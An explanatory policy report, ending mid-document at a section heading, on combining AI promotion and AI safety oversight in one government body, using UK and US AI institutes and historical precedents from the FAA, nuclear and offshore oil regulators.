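# Combining AI promotion and AI safety oversight in one government body

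## What does it mean for one body to promote AI and oversee its safety?

Governments want the artificial intelligence industry to grow, for the sake of jobs, exports and national strength, and they want to keep its products from hurting people. Many of them give both tasks to one organisation, or to offices that share a ministry. In the best-known precedent, a 1958 US law required the agency that regulated air safety to promote flying as well, and Congress removed the promotional wording in October 1996, five months after the ValuJet crash in Florida, as Lunken recounts in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* Aviation writers call the double task a "dual mandate". A term that also fits other industries is *combined mandate*, meaning a body's duty both to promote an industry and to oversee its safety.

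### Promotion and oversight as acts

*Promotion* is government action meant to make an industry grow. Money is the obvious form. The US Commerce Department's semiconductor research office signed a $500 million award with SandboxAQ, a company that works on AI and quantum technology, and the announcement appears beside AI evaluation work in the news listings of NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which belongs to the same department. Governments also promote AI by using it themselves. The British Cabinet Office leads a drive to spread AI through the civil service, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Lobbying abroad counts too. America's AI testing centre has the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", in the words of its mission page, NIST's *Center for Advancing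 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the current administration's term for AI of every kind.)

*Oversight* means testing, standard-setting, licensing, inspection and enforcement aimed at preventing harm. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech by Britain's AI minister, gives an example from the 19th century. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but the state had no means of enforcing them, so in 1833 it created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

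Much of the oversight of AI so far consists of testing. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and *pre-deployment testing* means examining a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its developer releases it. CAISI focuses on how a model could contribute to cyberattacks and to biological or chemical weapons. The American and British institutes also ran a joint pre-deployment test, which NIST announced when both still had "safety" in their names.

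Both definitions depend on an act's purpose, because the effects of promotion and oversight overlap. A convincing safety test makes customers more willing to buy, and a grant to a company may pay for safety research.

### Four places where the two tasks can meet

A body's *stated purpose* is the first sign of whether it both promotes AI and oversees its safety. CAISI's mission page lists both evaluating risks and defending American firms against foreign rules among its tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, describes its work as research into what advanced AI can do and how to reduce the risks. A purpose may be set out in a statute or in a mission statement that officials can rewrite whenever they like. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) published the text of a bill that would establish an AI centre at NIST and list its activities in law.

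A *growth duty* legally requires a regulator to "have regard" to economic growth, or take it into account, when it does its main job. It does not require the regulator to deliver any amount of growth. British regulators have had this duty since March 2017, and ministers extended it to the communications, energy and water regulators in May 2024, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Growth Duty*. Practice varies, and 71% of the regulators surveyed in the National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026) reported implementing the duty.

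A testing institute devoted only to safety may still have a *parent ministry* whose main aim is growth. AISI did until July 2026, when the government abolished the technology ministry. Responsibility for AI growth, investment and infrastructure moved to the business department, while AISI moved to the Prime Minister's office and the Cabinet Office (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*).

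Even where the split looks clean on paper, it also matters who sets the budget, appoints the head and gives the instructions. The AI minister serves in both departments. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, a role that included work on economic growth. When Leung stepped back from the two posts, the minister credited Leung both for building AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government makes it easier to build data centres, in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In Washington, the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage CAISSI, and three of its senior staff were to start reporting to them, according to a report by the news site The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials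 to move to White House* (2026).

None of this proves that anyone softened a test. Ministers can use their control to widen oversight as well as to narrow it. In a 2025 letter to Parliament from the UK government, a minister described instructing AISI to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which is broader than testing only those whose makers volunteer. The autumn 2026 Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

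AI promotion and safety oversight always meet somewhere in a government's chain of command. The British Prime Minister now chairs a cabinet committee charged with both unlocking AI's opportunities and managing it safely, and it is hard to see how a head of government could avoid responsibility for both. It is therefore more useful to compare governments by how far up the two tasks meet. *Structural separation* gives promotion and oversight to different organisations with different heads and budgets. *Internal separation* gives them to different units of one organisation, with rules that keep the units apart. The British arrangement is closer to structural separation, though sharing a minister weakens the separation.

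### Evaluators, standards bodies and regulators

The word "oversight" suggests an inspector who can shut the factory. Few AI institutes can do anything of the kind.

An *evaluator*, such as AISI, tests and advises. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. It relies on goodwill, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading American developers to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. A regulator with the right powers could have ordered developers to do what the AI minister only urged in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026): "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

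A *standards body* writes norms that firms may adopt or ignore. NIST has done this for a century in other fields, and its page *Super intelligence*, revised in September 2026, describes its AI work as research, testing, guidelines and standards. CAISSI, part of NIST, both evaluates models under voluntary agreements with their developers and helps industry draw up voluntary standards.

A *regulator* can compel and punish. The main example among specialised AI bodies is the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

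Whether a body is a regulator or an evaluator affects where to look for damage. If promotion distorts a regulator, the signs are rules it never writes and fines it never imposes. An evaluator doesn't write rules or impose fines, so the distortion would show in which models it tests, how bluntly it reports and whether it publishes at all. But an evaluator that depends on companies for access has a reason to stay on good terms with them even if nobody has asked it to promote anything. A gentle report from AISI would therefore be weak evidence, on its own, that a combined mandate had distorted its work.

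### What a combined mandate is not

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It describes how a body behaves, whereas a combined mandate is a set of duties the body has been given. An agency responsible only for safety can be captured, for instance because its staff hope for jobs in the industry or get all their information from it, and an agency that also has promotional duties can be strict. Whether a combined mandate makes capture more likely is an empirical question.

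Every regulator counts costs, and doing so does not amount to promoting an industry. If a test costs AI developers £2 million a year and prevents £500,000 of harm, a regulator can drop it simply because the costs exceed the benefits. If the test prevents £5 million of harm and the regulator drops it because ministers want the developers to open offices in London, growth has become a goal that competes with safety. Lost investment is, up to a point, one more cost to count, but a promoter also values the industry's growth in itself, over and above what the public gets from it.

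Growth duties are a borderline case. Under the British duty, regulators should act only when necessary and in proportion, which is ordinary weighing of costs. But the explanatory notes to the *Deregulation Act 2015*, which created the duty, give as one reason for it that regulators tended to treat growth as subsidiary to their statutory duties. A safety regulator arguably should treat growth that way. The Department for Business and Trade's *Growth Duty Statutory Guidance* (2024) also goes beyond weighing costs and calls for regulators to "anticipate and facilitate change" as new technologies and business models arrive. However, the duty concerns growth in the whole economy, not any one industry, so a regulator might fulfil it by preventing an expensive disaster. The duty is best treated as a weak form of combined mandate.

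Wanting both innovation and regulation is different from wanting one body to handle both. In *The Dual Imperative*, Carvão (2024) argues that AI needs the two together, partly because regulation gives companies a reason to invest in safety research. That argument is about a country's policy as a whole, so someone could fully accept it and still want two agencies.

### Three hard cases

A voluntary safety standard does not become promotion just because it also helps firms sell. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers certifying the methods of AI assurance firms, private companies that check other companies' AI systems. According to the roadmap, this could ease British firms' access to foreign markets, since global technical standards underpin this kind of certification. The test is whether the body would write the standard differently without that benefit.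 This test raises more concern about CAISI, because its mission includes working with NIST staff "to ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". That gives its officials a reason to prefer a standard that suits American products over a stricter one that does not.

A regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator relaxes some rules so a firm can try out a product for a limited time under supervision, is harder to classify. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016. If the purpose is to get products to market sooner, relaxing the rules is promotion and supervising the trial is oversight, so the regulator has a combined mandate on a small scale, regardless of what its founding law contains. But if the regulator relaxes the rules to learn how a product behaves before writing permanent ones, the whole exercise is oversight. Most sandboxes probably mix the two purposes. A practical clue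 to the balance is whether the regulator counts incidents and lessons at the end, or launches and investment.

The last case is a safety institute that the government expects to build an exportable testing industry. AISI has been linked to this idea almost from the start. The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) treated the institute as part of a British head start in a market that no country yet dominated. The technology ministry, DSIT, planned to work with AISI on assurance research as one way to unlock the market's "global potential". AISI now helps to anchor the innovation and measurement side of the resulting programme, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, by the technology trade association techUK. The government's roadmap put the market at 524 companies and about £1 billion of value added in 2024, and projected more than £18.8 billion by 2035.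 Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to anchor the whole sector, which they acknowledge would need a political decision to widen its mandate.

Promoting the AI assurance industry would not directly give AISI a combined mandate over frontier AI, because AISI would be promoting the firms that test AI companies, not the AI companies themselves. If anything, a growing market for tests would give AISI a reason to want more of them. But the testers also benefit when AI spreads, since the £18.8 billion projection assumes that the country removes barriers to widespread AI adoption. AISI would also have a combined mandate in the full sense over the assurance firms if it both helped them grow and judged their quality. Their quality is a current concern, as the roadmap cites an estimate that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a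 form of structural separation, though they do not present it as such, in which AISI would help set the requirements and the UK Accreditation Service, a separate body, would handle certification.

The table places the main bodies on the four levels.

| Body | Stated purpose | Duty to consider growth | Parent ministry | Budget, head and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation regulator | Both from 1958; safety first since 1996 | Encouraging aviation remains a listed consideration | Transportation | President and Congress |
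| CAISSI | Both | No separate duty | Commerce, which also funds industry | Commerce Secretary, with White House officials |
| AISI | Research on risks and safeguards | None | Cabinet Office, beside AI strategy and adoption | Ministers who also want AI growth |
| EU AI Office | Both | The AI Act's aims include innovation | The Commission's digital department | European Commission |
| UK sector regulators | Mostly protection | Yes, for listed regulators | Varies by sector | Mostly ministers; some raise industry fees |
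| China's agencies | Varies by agency | Generative AI rules stress development and security equally | Several | Communist Party and State Council |

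## What did aviation's dual mandate do, and what did removing it change?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), America's air safety regulator, is the standard example for people who argue that promotion and oversight should be split. Congress removed only part of the agency's promotional duty in 1996, although they usually assume it removed all of it. They also usually assume that the duty made the agency worse at safety, which is plausible but less well supported than its popularity suggests.

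### Why Congress joined the two

The *Federal Aviation Act of 1958* listed five matters for the head of the new agency to consider as being in the public interest, without ranking safety above growth. One was to regulate air commerce so as "to best promote its development and safety" and meet the needs of national defence. Another was "the promotion, encouragement, and development of civil aeronautics". The rest concerned airspace, research and a shared civil and military system of air traffic control.

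The idea of pairing promotion with safety oversight goes back to 1926, when the federal government began to license pilots and aircraft, partly because the industry hoped federal rules would persuade a nervous public to fly. The *Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938* (1938) contained a section headed "Fostering of air commerce", and the 1958 Act has one with the same heading.

In 1958, Congress mainly wanted a single authority over the airspace. Two airliners had collided over the Grand Canyon two years earlier, killing 128 people. The new agency would regulate airline safety and control both civilian and military use of the airspace, as Harris explains in *Federal Aviation Act (1958)*. Congress kept the promotional wording from the older law. It probably looked harmless, since the same spending on radar and radio beacons made flying safer and helped airlines grow.

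### What critics alleged after ValuJet 592

ValuJet, a low-cost airline, started flying in October 1993 and expanded very quickly. On 11 May 1996, the crew of its Flight 592 reported smoke in the cabin and turned back towards Miami. The aircraft crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. Its forward hold carried oxygen generators, perhaps more than 100, packed in cardboard without safety caps.

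After the ValuJet crash, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña and FAA head David Hinson insisted that the airline was safe. On 17 June the FAA grounded it for "serious deficiencies" in its maintenance, as Government Executive reported in *ValuJet Crash Claims More Victims* (1996). The next day Peña asked Congress to make safety the FAA's single primary mission.

Critics alleged that officials had known about ValuJet's problems and left it flying. *Aviation Safety* (1996), the transcript of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on 25 June, provides good support for this. Senator William Cohen testified that in 1994 an inspector found that a ValuJet aircraft had made 148 flights while unfit to fly. In a February 1996 memo, FAA staff recommended considering an immediate recertification, which would have made the airline prove again that it was fit to operate. According to Congressman James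 Oberstar, the memo sat on a desk and never reached Hinson.

Critics also alleged that officials held back because they liked what new low-fare airlines were doing for the market. Hinson had run a start-up airline himself, and some in Washington wondered whether he had gone out of his way to help newcomers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A Call for FAA to Change, From Ground Up*. Eighteen days before the crash, Peña had celebrated the 39 new jet airlines the department had certified since early 1993 and mentioned an office that helped applicants through the process. His remarks show enthusiasm for new airlines at the top of the department, but not that anyone spared ValuJet because of it.

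The most direct evidence came from Mary Schiavo, the department's inspector general, who testified under oath that in the early 1990s the head of the FAA had asked in writing for an end to investigations of counterfeit aircraft parts, "because we have got to promote aviation". If the letter was worded that way, an official was using the promotional duty as a reason to stop safety work. But earlier in the same testimony, Schiavo described what seems to be the same letter and said the reason given was that the investigations would cost the airlines money. A regulator with no promotional duty could make that objection too.

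Much of the other testimony pointed to poor management. Cohen described an inspector who had spent two decades on small aircraft, was transferred to large jets and did not know how to open the door. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996), testimony given in April by Congress's audit office, warned that the FAA might never have enough resources to inspect every pilot, aircraft and facility, and so had to focus its inspections on the greatest risks. Yet the FAA had inspected ValuJet almost 5,000 times before the crash, by Schiavo's count, and nobody with the power to ground the airline had acted on the results.

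### What Congress struck out and what it kept

Lunken writes that Congress removed the word "promoting" and added language about safety, which is correct but incomplete. Congress titled the relevant section of the October 1996 reauthorisation act (*104th Congress Public Law 264*) "Elimination of dual mandate". The table compares the wording just before that act with the current text of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*.

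| Provision | Before October 1996 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| FAA's considerations, section 40101(d): priority | No ranking | Safety and security are "the highest priorities" |
| Same list: how to regulate | In the way that best promotes development and safety | In the way that best promotes safety |
| Same list: civil aeronautics | "Promoting, encouraging, and developing" it | "Encouraging and developing" it, including new technology |
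| FAA Administrator's duty, section 40104(a) | Encourage civil aeronautics and air commerce | Encourage civil aeronautics and the safety of air commerce |
| Transportation Secretary's considerations, section 40101(a) | "Promoting, encouraging, and developing" aviation | Unchanged |

The FAA therefore still has a legal duty to encourage the development of aviation, under a heading that begins with "Promotion". The House had wanted to strike the promotional language from section 40104 as well, but the negotiators who merged the two bills kept the Senate's milder version. They wrote in their report to the U.S. Congress that they intended the change to address "any public perceptions" that promotion could conflict with safety, not to alter the FAA's organisation or functions. Senator Olympia Snowe said in the Congressional Record (1996) that the same bill would make safety "the sole mission of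 the agency", but the negotiators' description fits the text better.

Congress also left unchanged the part of the law closest to the complaint about ValuJet. The U.S. Code still lists "encouraging entry into air transportation markets by new and existing air carriers" among the things the Transportation Secretary must consider in economic regulation. Peña had celebrated this policy in April 1996. It belonged to the FAA's parent department, so a reform of the FAA's own list could not change it.

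Congress has since added promotional duties. In October 2018 it instructed the Secretary of Transportation to "vigorously defend" approvals of American aerospace products abroad. In 2024 it told the FAA Administrator to seek safety agreements with other countries that would, among other things, secure access to foreign markets for American manufacturers. The Administrator must also have a strategy for helping the industry export.

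### Did the agency behave differently afterwards?

In one important case the FAA did become stricter. After a DC-9 landed at Nashville in 1988 with a fire in its hold, the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent accident investigator, urged the FAA to require equipment for detecting and putting out such fires. The ValuJet crew still had neither kind of equipment in 1996. In February 1998 the FAA ordered airlines to install both. The timing is consistent with the safety-first mandate having made a difference, but the 110 deaths are enough to explain the rule without it.

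GAO later judged the oversight system effective in *Aviation Safety* (2005) and called the FAA's safety efforts "generally strong" in *Aviation Safety* (2006). Neither review tested the effect of the 1996 change in wording. The 2005 testimony recommended that the FAA better evaluate its own programmes. If the agency had trouble telling which of them worked, outsiders had little chance of isolating the effect of deleting a few words from its mandate.

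The effect of removing the dual mandate is hard to isolate because so much else changed at the same time. The 1996 act also gave the FAA more independence from its parent department over rules, staff and purchasing, and raised its budget by $1.39 billion. A White House commission recommended a national goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years (described in GAO's *Aviation Safety and Security*). A better test would compare similar decisions before and after 1996, such as how long the FAA took to adopt the safety board's recommendations or how soon it suspended airlines with bad inspection reports. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effects of the law from those of the crash and the embarrassment that followed.

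### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, more than twenty years after Congress voted to eliminate the dual mandate. Much of the certification work was done through *delegation*, in which the overseen company's own staff carry out checks on the regulator's behalf. The 1958 Act already allowed powers to be delegated to private persons, because a government agency could not employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. A programme the FAA created in 2005 let companies themselves hold the delegated authority and select the employees who used it. The FAA initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

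The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty reading could set it off, and it could activate repeatedly. Boeing first designed it for a narrow range of high-speed conditions, but in 2016 extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far.

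Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep pilot training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots of older 737s needed simulator training. The FAA group that decided on training did so without knowing that MCAS had been expanded, and the pilots' manuals left the system out. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group. A jury later acquitted the only one whom prosecutors charged. Other Boeing employees had told a different part of the FAA about the expansion, but, as with the ValuJet memo, the information did not reach the people in the agency who needed it.

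On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, killing 189 people. The FAA warned pilots about the problem within days. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 and bringing the total to 346.

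China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after. The FAA maintained that it had no basis for grounding the MAX, then did so on 13 March. Its safety-first mandate had not ended the habit of reassuring the public, which Peña and Hinson had shown in 1996. An expert quoted by The Christian Science Monitor that year had named China as one of two countries that still combined promotion and safety in one body. China also had no manufacturer like Boeing to protect.

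Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about their designs, and the FAA must approve the individual company employees who do delegated work. Managers who interfere with those employees face fines. The law also restricts delegation for new and unusual safety-critical features until the FAA has examined the assumptions behind them. These provisions govern how information and authority pass between manufacturers and the FAA. The same law amended section 40104 to add work on international safety but left the duty to encourage aviation unchanged.

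### The office that still promotes launches

The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches, where the combined mandate is still explicit. Federal law requires the Transportation Secretary to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" private launches while protecting public safety, and the Secretary has assigned this work to the FAA. The Reason Foundation's *Fixing FAA's air traffic control safety conflict* notes that this duty outlasted the 1996 reform. The launch office had joined the FAA only in 1995. The Senate's version of the 1996 bill would have amended the launch law, but negotiators dropped that provision.

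The FAA does similar work under two mandates, one for aviation and one for space launches that includes promoting the industry. Comparing them may not show much about the effect of promotional wording, because the two sides of the agency would probably behave differently whatever their mandates. A launch mainly endangers people who have agreed to the risk, whereas airline passengers expect the state to have checked the aircraft. The launch side is more lenient in some ways, partly because Congress has barred the FAA until 2028 from most regulation of the safety of people who ride on commercial spacecraft, so that the industry has time to learn. But Congress chose that leniency, and an office with no promotional duty would have to obey it too. Within its powers the FAA can be strict. In 2024 it proposed fines of $633,009 against SpaceX, by far the largest launch company, for alleged licence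 violations.

### Why did so little seem to change?

One explanation is that the wording never mattered much, because officials respond to budgets, careers and the last crash, and rarely consult a list of policy considerations before grounding an airline. Bud Shuster, who chaired the House transport committee in 1996, called the promotion issue "a red herring", saying the law already made safety the FAA's prime mission. He was half right, since safety came first in the Secretary's list for economic regulation but not in the FAA's own list. The main evidence against this explanation is the letter that Schiavo described.

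Others can reply that the reform was too small for us to learn anything from. Congress kept the duty to encourage aviation, left the parent department's promotional policies alone and told the FAA that it need not reorganise. It never tried structural separation, so the MAX is not evidence that structural separation fails. This is a fair point, but it also means that 1996 is not an example of a successful split. Schiavo, who blamed the dual mandate, had warned before the vote that deleting the promotional language would be "a simple word fix" without a change of culture.

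The MAX supports a third explanation, that regulators grow close to companies because they depend on them for knowledge. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than the FAA's did, and the FAA relied on them to say which changes mattered. An agency with no promotional duty would have had the same problem unless it could hire more experts. Dependence is a good explanation for the failures before the first crash but a weaker one for the months that followed, because by December 2018 the FAA had its own estimate of the danger and still chose to wait. Sympathy for an important manufacturer, confidence in the coming software fix, or an ordinary reluctance to ground hundreds of aircraft may have contributed to that decision.

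These explanations can all be partly true, and they suggest different remedies. If dependence is the main problem, moving promotion to another agency would leave most of it in place. A full separation might still work if the 1996 reform did not go far enough.

### Why accident rates cannot settle it

Fatal airline accidents are so rare that we can learn little about the quality of oversight by comparing yearly crash totals from before and after 1996. In 1996, 380 people died in accidents involving large American airlines, the most in 11 years, and two crashes accounted for most of the deaths, according to GAO (1997). Two years later, no passengers died on American commercial flights, as a member noted in the record of the U.S. Congress, although the safety board and the inspector general still wanted the FAA to do more. If the true risk stayed constant at two fatal accidents a year, chance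 alone would produce a year with none about 14% of the time, and a year with four or more about as often.

Longer periods reduce that noise but bring in other causes. The safety board's chairman said at the 1996 hearing that the fatal accident rate had fallen by almost 75% between 1967 and 1995. The FAA had its full promotional duty throughout that period. Better engines, cockpit warning systems and training all helped, and a further fall after 1996 could be the same trend continuing. The earlier fall doesn't show that the dual mandate was harmless, because the rate might have dropped faster without it.

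The accident rates of American carriers also exclude the most important case, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft, but the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian.

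## What happened when nuclear and offshore oil regulators were split?

In 1996 Congress changed the FAA's duties but did not split the agency. Governments have gone further with three energy regulators. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and its offshore oil agency in 2010 and 2011, though it has since reunited most of the offshore agency. Japan moved nuclear safety regulation out of its industry ministry after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. These cases are closer to a test of structural separation than the FAA case is, although each government acted under pressure and changed much else at the same time.

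### The Atomic Energy Commission

Until 1954 the US government had a near-monopoly on nuclear technology. Congress then opened it to private companies, mostly because it feared other countries would take the lead in civilian nuclear power. It gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the job of promoting the new industry and protecting the public from its hazards, on top of making weapons. To promote the industry, the AEC offered from 1955 to do research for reactor builders in its own laboratories, subsidise the builders' own research, and lend them nuclear fuel free for seven years (Walker and Wellock, 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*).

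In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts found too little information to be confident that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. In August the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional permit. Harold Vance, who voted with the majority, admitted that the commissioners would not ordinarily do this, but said that waiting for the safety answers "might delay a very important program".

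This is better evidence against a combined mandate than most of what came out after ValuJet, because an official openly gave the promotional goal as a reason for relaxing the usual standard. However, the permit covered only construction, and the utilities still had to settle the safety questions before they could operate the reactor. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies later melted, without releasing radiation.

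Congressional staff considered separate agencies soon after the Detroit permit but advised against them, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would have had trouble recruiting qualified people. Congress instead made the safety panel's reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC then tried internal separation, giving regulation its own director in 1961 and moving the regulators to a different site in 1963.

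### Why did both sides want a split?

Reactor orders boomed in the 1960s. The AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while its staff for that work grew by half, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. According to Longstreth and colleagues, a 1971 court ruling that required the AEC to review each plant's environmental effects then added about two years to pending applications. The AEC faced complaints from utilities about delays and from opponents of nuclear power about lenient regulation.

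The AEC was already becoming stricter before it was split. In June 1971 it proposed design objectives that would in effect cut the radioactive releases it allowed from nuclear plants about 100-fold, and the industry protested. That October a new chairman, James Schlesinger, warned an industry audience not to expect the AEC to fight the industry's political and commercial battles. The AEC still had its full promotional duty, so leadership and public pressure can evidently move a combined body some way towards safety.

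Critics of nuclear power wanted a separate regulator because they thought the promoters were overruling the safety staff. But President Nixon wanted one that could concentrate on licensing plants and, presumably, license them faster, and he asked Congress for it after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. President Ford signed the resulting law on 11 October 1974, and the two successor agencies opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, rules and inspection. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over reactor development and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

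### What followed the nuclear split

The NRC had final authority over safety, which the AEC's regulatory staff never had. Otherwise, it largely continued the work that staff had done for two decades. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the NRC was "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not put safety first. One NRC commissioner thought the agency was still geared to nurturing a growing industry.

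Four years of separation had therefore not removed the habits that the split was meant to end. Some of them probably came with the AEC's staff. But Nixon had wanted the new agency so that licensing would get more attention, and the investigators found that it was preoccupied with licensing.

The NRC became much tougher after the accident. It suspended new operating licences until February 1980 and began stationing two resident inspectors at every plant. In 1987 it issued eight times as many fines as in 1978. Since both years were after the split, the accident explains the increase better than the new structure does. The split may still have helped, because an agency that also had to promote nuclear power would have found it harder to stop licensing for most of a year.

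Licensing times are also hard to interpret. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first reactor received its operating licence in 1976, six years after its construction permit. The second received its licence in 1987, after 13 years. The AEC had issued both construction permits, but the second reactor was still unfinished when the Three Mile Island accident led to new rules and demand for new plants collapsed. Accidents are too rare for a useful comparison, since one commercial reactor partly melted under each agency.

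### The Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982, after congressional hearings about inefficiency in how the government ran offshore energy. MMS leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and inspected the rigs. Stricter inspections could therefore reduce the production that the agency's other work depended on.

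Some of MMS's oversight was very poor. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) revealed that MMS accepted a spill response plan from BP that did not discuss how to stop a deepwater blowout and listed walruses among the animals of the Gulf of Mexico. Six years before the disaster, a consultant reported that the device for shutting off a runaway well might not work in deep water, but MMS required no changes.

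In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP, killed 11 workers and started an oil spill of about 4.9 million barrels. About a month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced the end of the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which he said had "three distinct and conflicting missions". Revenue collection went to a new office in October 2010. A year later the department divided the agency's remaining work between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which handled leasing and environmental review, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which inspected rigs and enforced the rules.

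After the spill, the department also strengthened its standards for well control and for blowout preventers, the devices that shut off a well, and required operators to adopt safety management systems. In 2025 its inspectors carried out about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures, or roughly nine per offshore structure, according to figures in the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the order that later reunited the bureaus. Without a comparable count from the MMS years, it is unclear whether the split increased inspections. Even a higher count would not prove that oversight had improved, as the almost 5,000 inspections of ValuJet showed.

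### Carrigan's case that conflicting duties were not the main problem

The usual account is that MMS went easy on oil companies because it also leased them seabed and depended on revenue from their production. The fullest challenge to this account is *Structured to Fail?*, a Harvard public policy dissertation (Carrigan 2012). It compared a broad set of US agencies, using the White House budget office's scores for how well programmes met their goals, and did find that regulators with other major duties performed worse on average. But that average does not show that splitting any particular agency would improve it, and Carrigan argues that combining the functions can sometimes be the better choice.

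One of Carrigan's reasons is coordination, since two functions may have conflicting goals and still need the same information. The person who decides where a company may drill and the person who checks the well both have to know a good deal about the geology and the hazards. Putting the two functions in separate agencies removes the conflict, but the agencies then have to share that information with each other. Carrigan points out that separating units within an agency involves the same trade-off, and MMS had already done this to some extent. Its revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado, far from the Louisiana office that oversaw drilling in the Gulf.

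Politics matters even more in his account of MMS. If Congress, the White House and the public all want more offshore oil, a regulator will feel that pressure whether or not it sells the leases. They did want more before the spill, and three weeks before the explosion President Obama announced plans to open new areas to drilling. *Why Agencies Fail*, a post on a Middlebury College site, argues that MMS was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf expected of it when it sped up BP's permit.

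Carrigan's argument seems strongest on revenue collection, whose staff already worked hundreds of miles from the offshore staff. It is less convincing on leasing and safety, which MMS ran in the same offshore programme. The federal commission that investigated the spill found in 2011 that giving one office both jobs had caused "a confusion of goals" and made the agency more susceptible to outside pressure. If so, politics and structure are compatible explanations, because the structure made political pressure harder to resist.

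Salazar announced the split while oil was still flowing and before the investigators had reported. A government under criticism can reorganise an agency much faster than it can hire drilling engineers. *Reform in Real Time*, a later chapter by Carrigan, links the break-up to public and political attitudes at the time.

### Japan after Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) handled only safety, but it was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. The same ministry was therefore responsible for both promotion and safety.

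In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Critics said NISA had been too close to the power companies to insist on proper precautions, and Prime Minister Naoto Kan was among those who called for taking it out of the industry ministry. Carrigan recounts that by mid-August the minister in charge of the crisis had announced a plan to merge NISA with an advisory safety commission and place the new body under the Environment Ministry. The government went further in 2012 and set up the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission that is legally independent but attached to the Environment Ministry for administration.

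The new authority wrote stricter rules in 2013 and required every reactor to meet them before restarting. The first reactor restarted in August 2015. In November 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was the first refusal under the new rules. NISA probably would not have done the same before 2011. But any Japanese regulator would have been stricter after Fukushima, wherever it was placed in government, so the effects of the disaster and the new structure are as hard to separate here as in the American cases.

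The separation also loosened a little in 2023, when parliament put the decision on how long old reactors may operate under a law that the industry ministry administers, though the authority must still find the reactors safe.

### The complaint that a safety-only regulator blocks useful technology

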